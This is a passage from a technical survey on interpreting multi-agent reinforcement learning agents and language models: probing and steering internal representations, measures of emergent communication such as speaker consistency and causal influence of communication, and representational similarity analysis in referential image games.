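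These interventions distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently, even in environments where coordination was optional. Grupen's dissertation reports that in one cooperative task, each agent relied heavily on its estimate of the other's orientation. Overriding an agent's concepts about itself showed how lazy it was, since disrupting an agent that contributes little only slightly reduces the team's performance. In a capture-the-flag game, one red agent performed worse only when Grupen overrode its estimates of a particular blue attacker and its own flag, a pattern that identified it as the defender. Its teammate, the attacker, depended on its estimates of both opponents and both flags.

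With more agents, such dependencies are harder to see. In a game where agents clean up pollution, the raw intervention results showed only that two agents were interfering with each other. Grupen fitted a sparse graph, which keeps only the strongest links between interventions. The graph connected the first agent's estimate of the nearest pollution to its estimate of the fourth agent's orientation.

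A loss of reward is good evidence that the policy uses a value, but weak evidence that it uses the value sensibly, since a false value can disrupt the agent's behavior in many ways. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that replacing mistaken estimates with correct ones recovered part of the performance that agents lost when moving from simulation to the real world. Such an improvement is harder to explain as disruption than a loss of reward is.

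### Intentions in Overcooked

The invented kitchen has a real counterpart in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game often used to test whether agents can work with strangers. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built an agent that infers its partner's intentions and uses them to choose its own policy. They defined intentions as a list of concepts, such as "pick up an onion from the onion pile," and trained a network to estimate the probability of each from observations. The game supplied the correct labels.

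They first train a varied pool of partners and sort them by how well they work together. If A and B are two separately trained pairs and J is the average score, their similarity is

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

For example, if each original pair scores 200 and the two mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400, or 0.7. An algorithm groups similar pairs into clusters, and the researchers train one specialist policy for each cluster. When the agent plays with an unfamiliar partner, it infers which cluster the partner resembles and switches to the matching specialist.

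The agent outperformed a single policy trained with the whole pool, and its advantage grew with the size of the pool. In a simpler signaling game, it also beat an agent that picked a policy from the pool at random, so having many policies does not fully explain the gain. The main strength of the design is that changing the inferred cluster changes the agent's behavior by construction. The design leaves open whether an ordinary agent, trained with the same partners but without an intention network, would develop anything similar.

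### Probing followed by intervention

The clearest example of an ordinary network that researchers probed and then edited successfully comes from Sokoban, a single-player game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure. For each square, linear probes on the agent's memory predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes on the raw observation.

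The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. A probe with several possible answers has a separate direction for each. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the agent's memory at squares along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

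| Level type and layer edited | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's route, layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, layer 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route, layer 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The percentages show how often the agent solved the level by the long route. Random vectors succeeded often enough that a 30 percent success rate would have meant little without the control. The probe vectors did much better in most cases, and they produced the specific behavior the researchers had predicted. But the plans are the agent's own, so the multi-agent equivalent would be to edit an agent's representation of its partner's route and check that the agent moves out of the way.

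### Beliefs in language models

Researchers have looked in language models' activations for representations of people's mistaken beliefs, mostly those of story characters with whom the model never interacts. For *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 1,296 short videos with accompanying text, in which a character either sees an event or misses it because a door is closed. They fitted linear probes to the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input, and found many heads that distinguished correct from incorrect statements of the character's belief. They then steered the model by shifting its most informative heads along the probe directions.

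| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video and text | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | 63.8% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, steered | 60.4% | 97.4% | 31.2% |

The last column counts matched pairs of stories in which the model got both versions right. Random guessing would do this 25 percent of the time, so steering brought LLaVA-Next-Video close to chance and Qwen2-VL slightly above it. GPT-4o (2024) looks perfect on false beliefs only because it nearly always answered as if the character had missed the event. Without the text, it favored the opposite answer. Li and colleagues warn that prompt quality can strongly affect such scores, which is one reason they examined the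 models' internals.

If every story about a mistaken character contains the same phrase, a probe may also learn to detect the phrase rather than the mistaken belief. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which studies speakers' intent, guards against this by matching the surface wording of its examples and testing each probe on a phrasing left out of its training. It also compares the probes with a classifier that uses only which words occur. It concludes that models represent a speaker's intent more reliably than they act on it.

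Steering can improve a model's answers without showing what the model represents. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used steering to raise the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, on 1,000 belief questions from 32.5 to 46.7 percent. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed that steering strengthened activations associated with perceiving emotion and weakened those associated with questioning. They infer that emotional understanding mediates the improvement. But steering could have caused the improvement and the activation changes separately. A stronger test would be to block the emotional activations and check whether the improvement disappears.

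The ability may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on such a task to a general mechanism for detecting divergence. A model that can distinguish an outdated record from the current state of the world could answer the same kind of question about a person's belief or an old map.

*TriEx* (2026) studies beliefs about actual opponents by having language models play poker and keep explicit profiles of the other players' tendencies. It changed the numbers in these profiles, left the rest of the prompt alone, and ran each condition 50 times per model. The models' decisions shifted, which shows that they use a profile given to them as input, but not that they would form and use a similar profile in their activations.

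### The gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how far an agent's actions depart from what its beliefs recommend. The beliefs are the agent's own, about its position, a key and a door in a grid printed as text, and there is no other agent. Probes on the activations of the model, gpt-oss-20b, give a probability for each possible state s. A separate model, fitted to the agent's choices, gives each state a value g. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

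R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where E averages over the decoded probabilities. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the goal is to its left and 10 percent sure that it is to its right, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.9 and going right 0.1, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.8.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned in text to 0.268 afterward, but the probes also identified its exact position less often, with accuracy falling from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. The actions became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, but those beliefs did not become more precise. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the fitted values. Before reasoning, the value model predicted only 29.2 percent of the agent's actions, while random guessing among four actions would get 25 percent right.

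Okcu and colleagues also tried to control the agent. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, exactly as often as a random direction of the same length. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice was far more effective, and switched the model's preference every time its eventual action had a probability below 0.7. The failed edit doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, because the probe at that location measured how settled the model's choice was, while the edit tried to change which action it chose. The researchers limit the negative result to the edits they tested.

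### Applying these methods to trained teams

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should apply probes, steering and similar methods directly to multi-agent networks after training. These methods work on existing agents, whereas designs with built-in concepts require retraining. Poupart and colleagues also think such designs often reduce performance and miss emergent behavior, but Grupen and colleagues found that concept-based policies performed as well as standard ones on their own tasks. The better argument for post-hoc methods is that an ordinary agent doesn't have to represent its teammate, so finding such a representation is informative.

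Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can produce convincing illusions, and that there is no correct explanation to check the results against. Researchers also have to choose which facts to probe for. Multi-agent settings add another difficulty because the other agents react. If an edit makes one cook fetch the plate, the partner may turn to the onions, which changes the situation for both from then on. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore combines two tests. One compares outputs under matched conditions, which isolates the immediate effect. The other removes a direction from the activations and lets the agents continue playing, so the measured effect includes all the agents' responses.

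## Whether a message informs and whether anyone listens

Messages are easier to study than a teammate's hidden plans, because researchers can record every symbol and replace any of them. But a message can carry information that the receiver ignores, as happened with the Guess Number agents, so researchers need to test the sender and the receiver separately.

Positive signaling means that I(m; o, a) > 0, where m is a message, o is an agent's observation and a is its action. Positive listening means that, for some observation o and some pair of messages m and m′, π(a | o, m) ≠ π(a | o, m′), where π is the receiver's policy. Researchers can establish positive signaling by watching the agents play. Establishing positive listening generally takes an intervention, because it depends on what the agent would have done if it had received a different message. Neither property requires communication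 to be useful. For example, a receiver that walked into a wall whenever it got a particular message, but not otherwise, would meet the definition of positive listening.

### Four measures

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

Researchers estimate these probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of speaker consistency scaled from 0 to 1. It calculates 1 − H(a | m = c)/H_max for each symbol c, where H_max is the largest possible entropy, and combines this with the matching score for predicting the symbol from the action. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement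 Learning* (2026) instead defines speaker consistency as the cosine similarity among messages about the same type of event, so a sender could get a perfect score by always sending the same message. Speaker consistency scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

Context independence measures how far each concept, such as a color, has a symbol of its own. For each concept c, let m_c be the symbol that most strongly indicates it, the one with the highest p(c | m). Then

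CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(m_c | c) p(c | m_c),

where the sum runs over all |C| concepts. If red and blue each have one symbol, CI is 1. If the sender switches at random between two symbols for red and between two others for blue, CI falls to 0.5, although every message still identifies the color.

Both of these measures describe the sender. Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the same formula as speaker consistency but replaces the sender's action with the receiver's next action. It still relies on counting, without any intervention.

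Causal influence of communication (CIC), which Ryan Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2019, does involve an intervention. In each game, the researchers give the receiver every possible message in turn, hold its observation fixed and record its action probabilities. They then compute

CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | o, m) log [ p(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ],

where p(a | o) = Σₘ p(m) p(a | o, m), and average the result over games. IC and CIC are both mutual information between a message and the receiver's action. IC pools the games before calculating it, while CIC calculates it within each game.

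### How pooling hides listening

Suppose a receiver copies the message in half the games and reverses it in the other half, depending on a cue it can see. The message is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both types of game.

| | Copying games | Reversing games | All games pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, a = 0 | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| m = 0, a = 1 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| m = 1, a = 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| m = 1, a = 1 | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
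| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the copying games, each of the two possible combinations has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under independence. The ratio is 2, its base-2 logarithm is 1, and the weighted sum is 1 bit. After pooling, every combination has the probability expected under independence, so the mutual information is zero. For a receiver that relies completely on the message, IC would therefore be 0 and CIC would be 1 bit. A less even mixture would hide less of this reliance. For example, IC would be 0.19 bits if the receiver copied in three quarters of the games.

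Lowe and colleagues describe a more natural case in which one agent truthfully announces its next action and the other makes the best reply. If the payoffs are random, the best reply to a given announcement is equally likely to be either action, so IC is zero on average even though the second agent uses every message.

IC can also mislead by being positive when the receiver ignores the message. Suppose both agents see a light that is equally likely to be red or green. The sender sends 0 for red and 1 for green, and the receiver ignores the message but chooses its action by the same rule. The message and action always match, so IC is 1 bit. Lowe and colleagues list a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening, but that holds only if no shared observation explains the correlation. CIC is zero here because changing the message while the light stays the same does not change the receiver's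 action.

CIC has its own weakness because Lowe and colleagues take the weights p(m) from the sender's policy in that particular game. If a sender always sends the same message in a given situation, that message has a weight of 1, p(a | o) equals p(a | o, m), and CIC is zero however closely the receiver follows the message. Giving every message equal weight avoids this problem.

### Consistent messages that nobody uses

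Lowe and colleagues trained two agents on matrix games and showed how far measures of signaling can mislead. Each agent chooses one of two, four or eight actions, and its own table gives its payoff for every combination of choices. Both agents see both tables, and their interests overlap only partly. They send one message each, in random order, and then act simultaneously. They have 4, 6 or 10 symbols to use, depending on the size of the game.

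When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate under any of the payoffs the researchers tried. They could adapt directly to each other's habits. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for each round, which made the other agent's choice harder to predict. Speaker consistency rose to 0.202 in the two-action games, where random messages would score about 0.001 and the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. Judging by this score and a plot of example policies, the agents appeared to be announcing their next moves.

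To check this, the researchers trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent received a random symbol instead of the one the other had sent, so messages could not affect anyone's reward.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
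| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency was about the same with scrambled messages as with real ones, and the average reward in the two-action games barely changed, at 1.42 compared with 1.43. The agents still signaled when the messages were scrambled, even though signaling could not have helped them.

The cause was the network's design. Each agent had shared layers that processed the payoffs, followed by one output layer for actions and another for messages. The action output can only draw straight boundaries between activations, so the shared layers learn to move apart situations that call for different actions. The message output also draws straight boundaries between these activations, so even with random weights it tends to produce different symbols for different actions. This explains why consistency stayed high when the researchers did not train the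 message output, and why it dropped when they gave messages a separate network. They describe it as disappearing completely in that case, which slightly overstates the drop in the four-action games, where consistency was still 0.124, compared with about 0.008 for random messages.

This explains why the agents signaled, but not why they ignored signals that did predict the other's move. Probes trained to predict that move from the agent's input or last hidden layer were not significantly less accurate when trained without the message. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which already provided the information in the message. Agents with a memory of the previous five rounds, trained with a different algorithm, showed the same pattern, with a consistency of 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

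Lowe and colleagues argue only that this failure can occur whenever actions and messages share layers, as they often do, not that it is common. Their experiment is also an unusually hard test for communication, since the agents' only private information was their own policies.

### A causal measure with the wrong zero

The researchers also used CIC to show that the agents were not listening, but the values they report cannot be mutual information.

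| | 2 actions, 4 symbols | 4 actions, 6 symbols | 8 actions, 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported minimum CIC | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Reported average CIC | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Largest possible mutual information | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
| Average minus minimum | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

If changing the message has no effect, then p(a | o, m) equals p(a | o), so the logarithm and CIC are both zero. The reported minimums are instead ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of symbols M. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the action, which is at most ln 2 with two actions, but every reported value exceeds its limit. The discrepancy remains in the conference version, which repeats the preprint's figures and formula.

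A likely explanation is a normalization error in the code. If the program averaged p(a, m) over the M messages to get p(a), instead of summing it, p(a) would be M times too small. The ratio inside the logarithm would then be M times too large, which would add ln M to every game's score. Subtracting ln M would give the correct values, shown in the last row.

The researchers' conclusion still holds after this correction. An average of 0.022 is about 3 percent of the maximum for two-action games. They also report that CIC was within 2 percent of its minimum in 89.3, 97.9 and 99.9 percent of games, from the smallest size to the largest. That cutoff relies on the mistaken nonzero minimum, since 2 percent above the true minimum of zero is still zero. With two actions the cutoff is 0.028, so messages had more than a negligible effect in about a tenth of those games.

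### Silencing, swapping and retraining

A simpler way to test whether trained agents use a channel is to silence it and see whether they do worse. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this test. A message of all zeros may be unlike anything the agents received in training, so their scores could fall even if the messages never contained anything useful.

Researchers still use this test. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) reports replacing every message from a trained policy with the constant 0. On a small grid that the agents could see in full, the success rate fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent. When they could see only part of it, the rate fell from 31.89 to 30.26 percent. The paper cites the drop on the fully visible grid as confirmation that the agents actively used the messages. But a difference of 0.8 points is small enough to be chance unless each condition included roughly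 12,000 games, the number needed for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it. If the agents with a channel get more reward, communication is probably helping. If both sets get the same reward, the channel may still be in use, because agents without one can do equally well through fixed conventions. Agents may also need messages less when they can sense each other's movements. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), partly coupled agents did only slightly better with a learned channel than without one.

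Researchers can test whether a particular pair of agents is listening by swapping in a real message from another situation, as in the shuffled Guess Number test. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) applies this to agents that plan paths around one another by exchanging and revising their intended moves. Shuffling the messages among the agents reduced their success, even though every message kept its normal structure. In another test, the agents kept revising their intentions, but their neighbors received only the initial version. Performance fell to about the same level as when the agents shared no intentions, which suggests that they depended on the updates.

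Extra input can help a receiver even if its content is irrelevant, for instance by triggering more computation. Recent studies of language models that exchange internal vectors control for this. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares the real message with no message, a message of similar length about another test question, and a message the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a control that uses random vectors with the same mean and variance as real messages. If performance falls with another question's message but not with no message, the mismatched message is misleading the receiver, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how much communication helps.

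### Effects that come later

Lowe and colleagues measured only how one symbol affects the receiver's next action. This was enough for games that last one round, but an agent with memory might hear that the treasure is in the fourth tunnel and turn toward it twenty steps later. Changing the message would not affect the next action, so one-step CIC would be zero. It could also be zero if the sender repeats "fourth tunnel" at every step, since changing only the latest message may make no difference when the receiver has already acted on the earlier ones.

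Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended CIC to cover all the messages the receiver has had so far. If x is the receiver's full history and x′ is the same history without messages, their measure is

CIC(x) = H(a | x′) − H(a | x),

the reduction in uncertainty about the receiver's action that comes from knowing the messages. To estimate it, they run the receiver's network with zeros in place of every message and train this silent version to predict the normal action probabilities. The training matters, because it teaches the network what to do with zeros, which would otherwise be unfamiliar input. The silent version then approximates how the receiver behaves on average over the messages it might have received.

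This measure still concerns a single action. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) follows the effect over time by measuring how far the receiver's action shifts toward the sender's new state one and two steps after the sender reports a change. In a separate test, researchers replace the report with silence, another message from the same sender or the sender's old intention, and score how accurately the receiver tracks the sender's state. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) studies messages that themselves arrive late. It measures a late message's gain over no message and its loss relative to the same message arriving on time.

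Measuring over longer periods takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible message sequences grows exponentially. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing only a small sample of messages from the sender's policy and following the behavior of nearby agents for a limited time. The result also becomes harder to interpret as the period grows, because the sender reacts to the receiver's changed behavior by sending different messages.

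### Rewarding influence

The measures can also serve as training goals. Agents often fail to start communicating because, as in the pooling equilibria of Lewis's game, neither gains by being the only one to use the channel. Jaques and colleagues addressed this by giving senders an extra reward for influence. At each step, agent k earns

r = αe + βc, with c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where e is the reward from the game, α and β are weights, sⱼ is what agent j sees, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The term p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is agent j's behavior averaged over the messages that k could have sent. Averaged over k's messages, the influence reward equals the mutual information that one-step CIC measures.

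Jaques and colleagues argue that the influence reward must lead to useful messages, even though it seems to invite manipulation. They trained the part of each network that chooses physical actions only on the game's reward, so a receiver has no incentive to respond to messages that don't help it. They tested this with groups of five self-interested agents in two games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Agents with the influence reward earned a total reward of 166 in Cleanup, compared with 89 for standard agents without a channel. In Harvest, the totals were 951 and 485. Agents with the influence reward also did better for most of training than agents that had a channel but no influence reward. In Cleanup, the best setting for α was zero, so the messages were trained on influence alone.

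Their evidence that the messages were meaningful is less clear. Speaker consistency was higher than in agents without the influence reward, but the matrix games show that speaker consistency is weak evidence of listening. IC was high only at steps where influence was at or above its average, and fewer than 10 percent of steps were above it. The researchers interpret this as selective listening, which is plausible, since a message about apples matters only occasionally. But IC is much more likely to be high when it is measured only at the moments when messages affected actions most. Across 100 training conditions per game, agents that were influenced more also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Listening may have increased the reward, or better training settings may have increased both listening and reward.

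An earlier experiment in the same paper had no message channel. One agent, rewarded for influencing others through its actions, learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its movement therefore signaled to a neighbor that there was an apple outside the neighbor's field of view. A test that examined only the message channel would miss this signal.

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward on two tasks with shared rewards and found no benefit. In one task, the sender and receiver each see a handwritten digit, and the receiver must give the sum. In the other, Treasure Hunt, treasure lies at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent can easily find it but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but would have to search for it. They argue that when the receiver is fixed, the influence reward does nothing to make the sender's messages informative, because the sender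 can maximize influence by sending whichever symbol changes the receiver's behavior most, regardless of which digit the sender sees.

They used two training biases instead. The signaling bias encourages messages that vary overall but are fairly predictable in any given situation, by minimizing

L = −E[ λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)² ],

where x is the sender's history, λ is a weight and H_target is the amount of randomness to keep. Maximizing mutual information directly had produced poor results. The listening bias rewards the receiver for acting differently from its silent version.

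| Addition to training | Digit sum: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Signaling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Both biases | 100% | 94% |

Each figure covers 50 runs. A digit run counted as successful if its final reward exceeded 0.2; the best possible reward without communication is 0.1. A Treasure Hunt run had to earn more than 13, the highest reward in 50 runs without a channel. In the digit task, the researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain by using the channel as well as possible. The sender's potential gain rose before the receiver's with the listening bias, and after it with the signaling bias. This supports their explanation that making one agent use the channel gives the other something to learn from.

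In Treasure Hunt, replacing the full listening measure with one-step CIC brought no improvement, apparently because the latest symbol was often redundant. In the run with the median reward, the sender found the rightmost tunnel and then kept reporting whether it held treasure. One symbol meant treasure in that tunnel about 75 percent of the time. When the researchers overrode the channel with this symbol after 100 steps, the receiver reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally. This is stronger evidence than a lower score after silencing the channel, because the researchers had predicted the specific change in behavior.

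Later work extends these ideas. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) adapts the signaling bias to messages made of real numbers, and *PIMAEX* (2025) builds on the influence reward to let agents give each other incentives. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), agents trained without a causal influence objective needed almost twice as many interactions to match those trained with it. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) rewards divergence between a receiver's policy given a message and its policy given an empty one. *MAGIC* (2026) rewards the influence of actions over several steps, and of the changes it tested, switching to a one-step version reduced performance the most.

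Once training rewards influence, a high CIC is no longer independent evidence of communication, because the agents may have learned to produce it for its own sake. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of making actions depend on messages are unhelpful. Researchers then need other evidence, such as the task reward or a prediction about what a particular message will make the receiver do.

### Causal discovery in collision avoidance

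Causal discovery infers cause and effect from recorded behavior without changing anything. In *What are you saying?*, Meli, Morasso and colleagues used it on three agents that each learned to broadcast a message of two numbers. The agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding, the same kind of task in which Matiisen and colleagues decoded partners' destinations.

The researchers first used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up the output's sensitivity to each component along the way. The agents' actions depended mostly on their own velocity and the position of one landmark, and the messages did not contribute significantly.

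They then applied the PCMCI+ algorithm to the recorded positions, velocities and messages. It links two variables if they still share information after accounting for the others, as measured by conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z). In the copying-and-reversing example, the message and the action have zero mutual information but 1 bit of conditional mutual information given the type of game. PCMCI+ linked different agents' messages to one another and, when two agents were heading for neighboring landmarks, linked each agent's messages to the other's position and velocity. Meli and colleagues conclude that these agents communicated to avoid colliding, and that the messages had a latent influence that the analysis of actions had missed.

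The two results are hard to reconcile. A message can affect the receiver's position only by passing through its network and changing an action. Integrated gradients may have missed such an effect, for instance if messages push an action in opposite directions in different situations and the effects cancel out when averaged. Alternatively, the causal links may be spurious. PCMCI+ assumes that the data include every common cause, but a message is computed from the sender's situation, and the receiver can also see the sender's position directly. Because the agents run in a simulator, the researchers could have settled the question by replaying the same moments with swapped messages and checking whether the two agents still kept apart.

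## What a symbol refers to: concepts or low-level input features

A message can inform the receiver and change its choice without meaning what researchers take it to mean. If a sender shown a dog and a car sends symbol 17 when the dog is the target, the symbol could mean "dog," "animal," "brown" or "the darker picture," and the agents would earn the same reward on that pair in each case. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) investigates which changes to a game would lead agents toward meanings like "dog" and "animal," which people would recognize as concepts.

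### The image game

The agents play the two-photograph referential game described earlier, using 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. The two photographs in a round always show different concepts. The sender always sees the target first, while the receiver sees the two in random order. VGG, a vision network already trained to classify photographs, converts each photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers, or in some runs 1,000 class scores, and the agents receive only these vectors, not the pixels.

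The experiments used two kinds of sender. The "informed" sender compares the two images feature by feature, while the "agnostic" sender is a general-purpose network. Both succeeded in at least 99 percent of test games. With 100 symbols available, informed senders used 38 or 58 of them, and agnostic senders used 2.

To test whether the symbols matched concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender most often used for them. They calculated purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group, using 20 broad categories such as mammal and weapon. Informed senders scored 32 to 46 percent, 17 to 27 points above random assignment, so the symbols were related to categories, but only loosely.

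The agnostic senders' two symbols seemed to separate living from non-living things. That cannot be the whole code. If a symbol depended only on the target, two living things would get the same symbol and the receiver would have to guess. With K symbols used equally often, a fraction 1/K of pairs would share a symbol, so the best possible accuracy would be

1 − 1/(2K),

or 75 percent with two symbols and 95 percent with ten. Agnostic senders reached 99 percent with two, and informed senders reached 100 percent with ten. Their choice of symbol must therefore depend partly on the distractor. One symbol might mean "the more animal-like of the two," and the sender could use it for a cat next to an apple but not for the same cat next to a dog.

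To encourage more general meanings, Lazaridou and colleagues also showed the sender and receiver different photographs of the same two concepts. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the agents could not rely on details of a particular photograph. The agents still succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of games, and the researchers report a small increase in purity. For informed senders with 100 symbols, purity rose from 41 to 45 percent, but the level expected by chance rose more, so the margin over chance shrank from 23 to 21 points. The margin shrank in three of the four setups common to both versions of the game. The purity results therefore give little reason to think that the change made the symbols more conceptual.

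### Comparing two representation spaces

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) rebuilt both games with the informed sender and examined the agents' internal vectors instead of their symbols. Each agent converts the 4,096 numbers into its own much shorter vector. Researchers can't compare these vectors directly, because the twelfth number in the sender's vector doesn't correspond to the twelfth in the receiver's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing the similarities between items in one agent's vectors with the similarities between the same items in the other's.

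For every pair of images, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors in one space, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They do the same in the other space. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which depends only on how each list ranks the pairs. A small invented example has two photographs of dogs and one of a car:

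| Pair | Similarity in the input (rank) | Similarity in the sender (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.9 (1) | 0.3 (3) |
| Dog 1 and car | 0.2 (2) | 0.8 (1) |
| Dog 2 and car | 0.1 (3) | 0.5 (2) |

For n pairs whose ranks differ by d, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Here the differences are −2, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. The sender treats the dogs as the least similar pair, although they are the most similar in the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni applied this method to 4,610 new photographs, which form about 10.6 million pairs.

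Both agents' representations were expected to stay close to the input, since vectors from the upper layers of VGG already reflect what kind of object a photograph shows. In the same-image game, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded, and in these the sender's and receiver's spaces agreed with each other at 0.98 but with the input at only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the agents agreed less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). The different-image game was much harder to learn, with only 19 of 100 runs succeeding. The agents agreed with each other at 0.90 and with the input at 0.40 and 0.37. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) later confirmed that agents' image representations align with each other while losing their connection to the input.

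Bouchacourt and Baroni found that the sender's representations grouped photographs by concept less strongly than the input did. They were testing whether the agents, which never have to tell two dogs apart, had learned to ignore differences between dogs. This could have lowered the RSA score while making their representations more conceptual. But two photographs of the same concept were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair in the input, and only 0.57 in the sender's space. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's space, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

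Still, 0.57 is above zero, so photographs of the same concept remained more alike than average. In the different-image game the figure was 1.07, and similarity within broad categories such as mammals rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.75. RSA also cannot show that information is missing. Stretching a few directions in a space can make it rank image pairs by similarity very differently from the input, yet a linear probe might still read the concept from it. These results show that the agents' spaces are organized less by concept than the input is, but they don't show that the spaces have lost information about concepts.

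### Playing with noise

As a more extreme test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the image vectors with random ones, drawing each number from a normal distribution and scaling each vector to the same length as the real inputs. The agents had never trained on such vectors. Random guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

| Trained on | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
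| Same-image game | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image game | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They also showed the sender each of 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, making each vector the target once. The sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99 percent of pairs. They take this as evidence that the sender compares the two inputs instead of labeling the target.

This last result is only weak evidence that the sender compares the two inputs. If the symbol stays the same when the other item in the pair becomes the target, the receiver cannot know which one to pick, so any successful code has to change its symbol on most pairs. An accuracy of 95 percent requires a change on at least 90 percent of them, assuming that the sender always sends its most probable symbol. A sender that sorted single vectors evenly into 100 arbitrary bins, without comparing them, would also change its symbol on 99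 percent of pairs. A better test would keep the target and replace the distractor, because a symbol that labels the target would stay the same, while one that expresses a comparison would often change. The accuracy limit for small vocabularies is better evidence of comparison.

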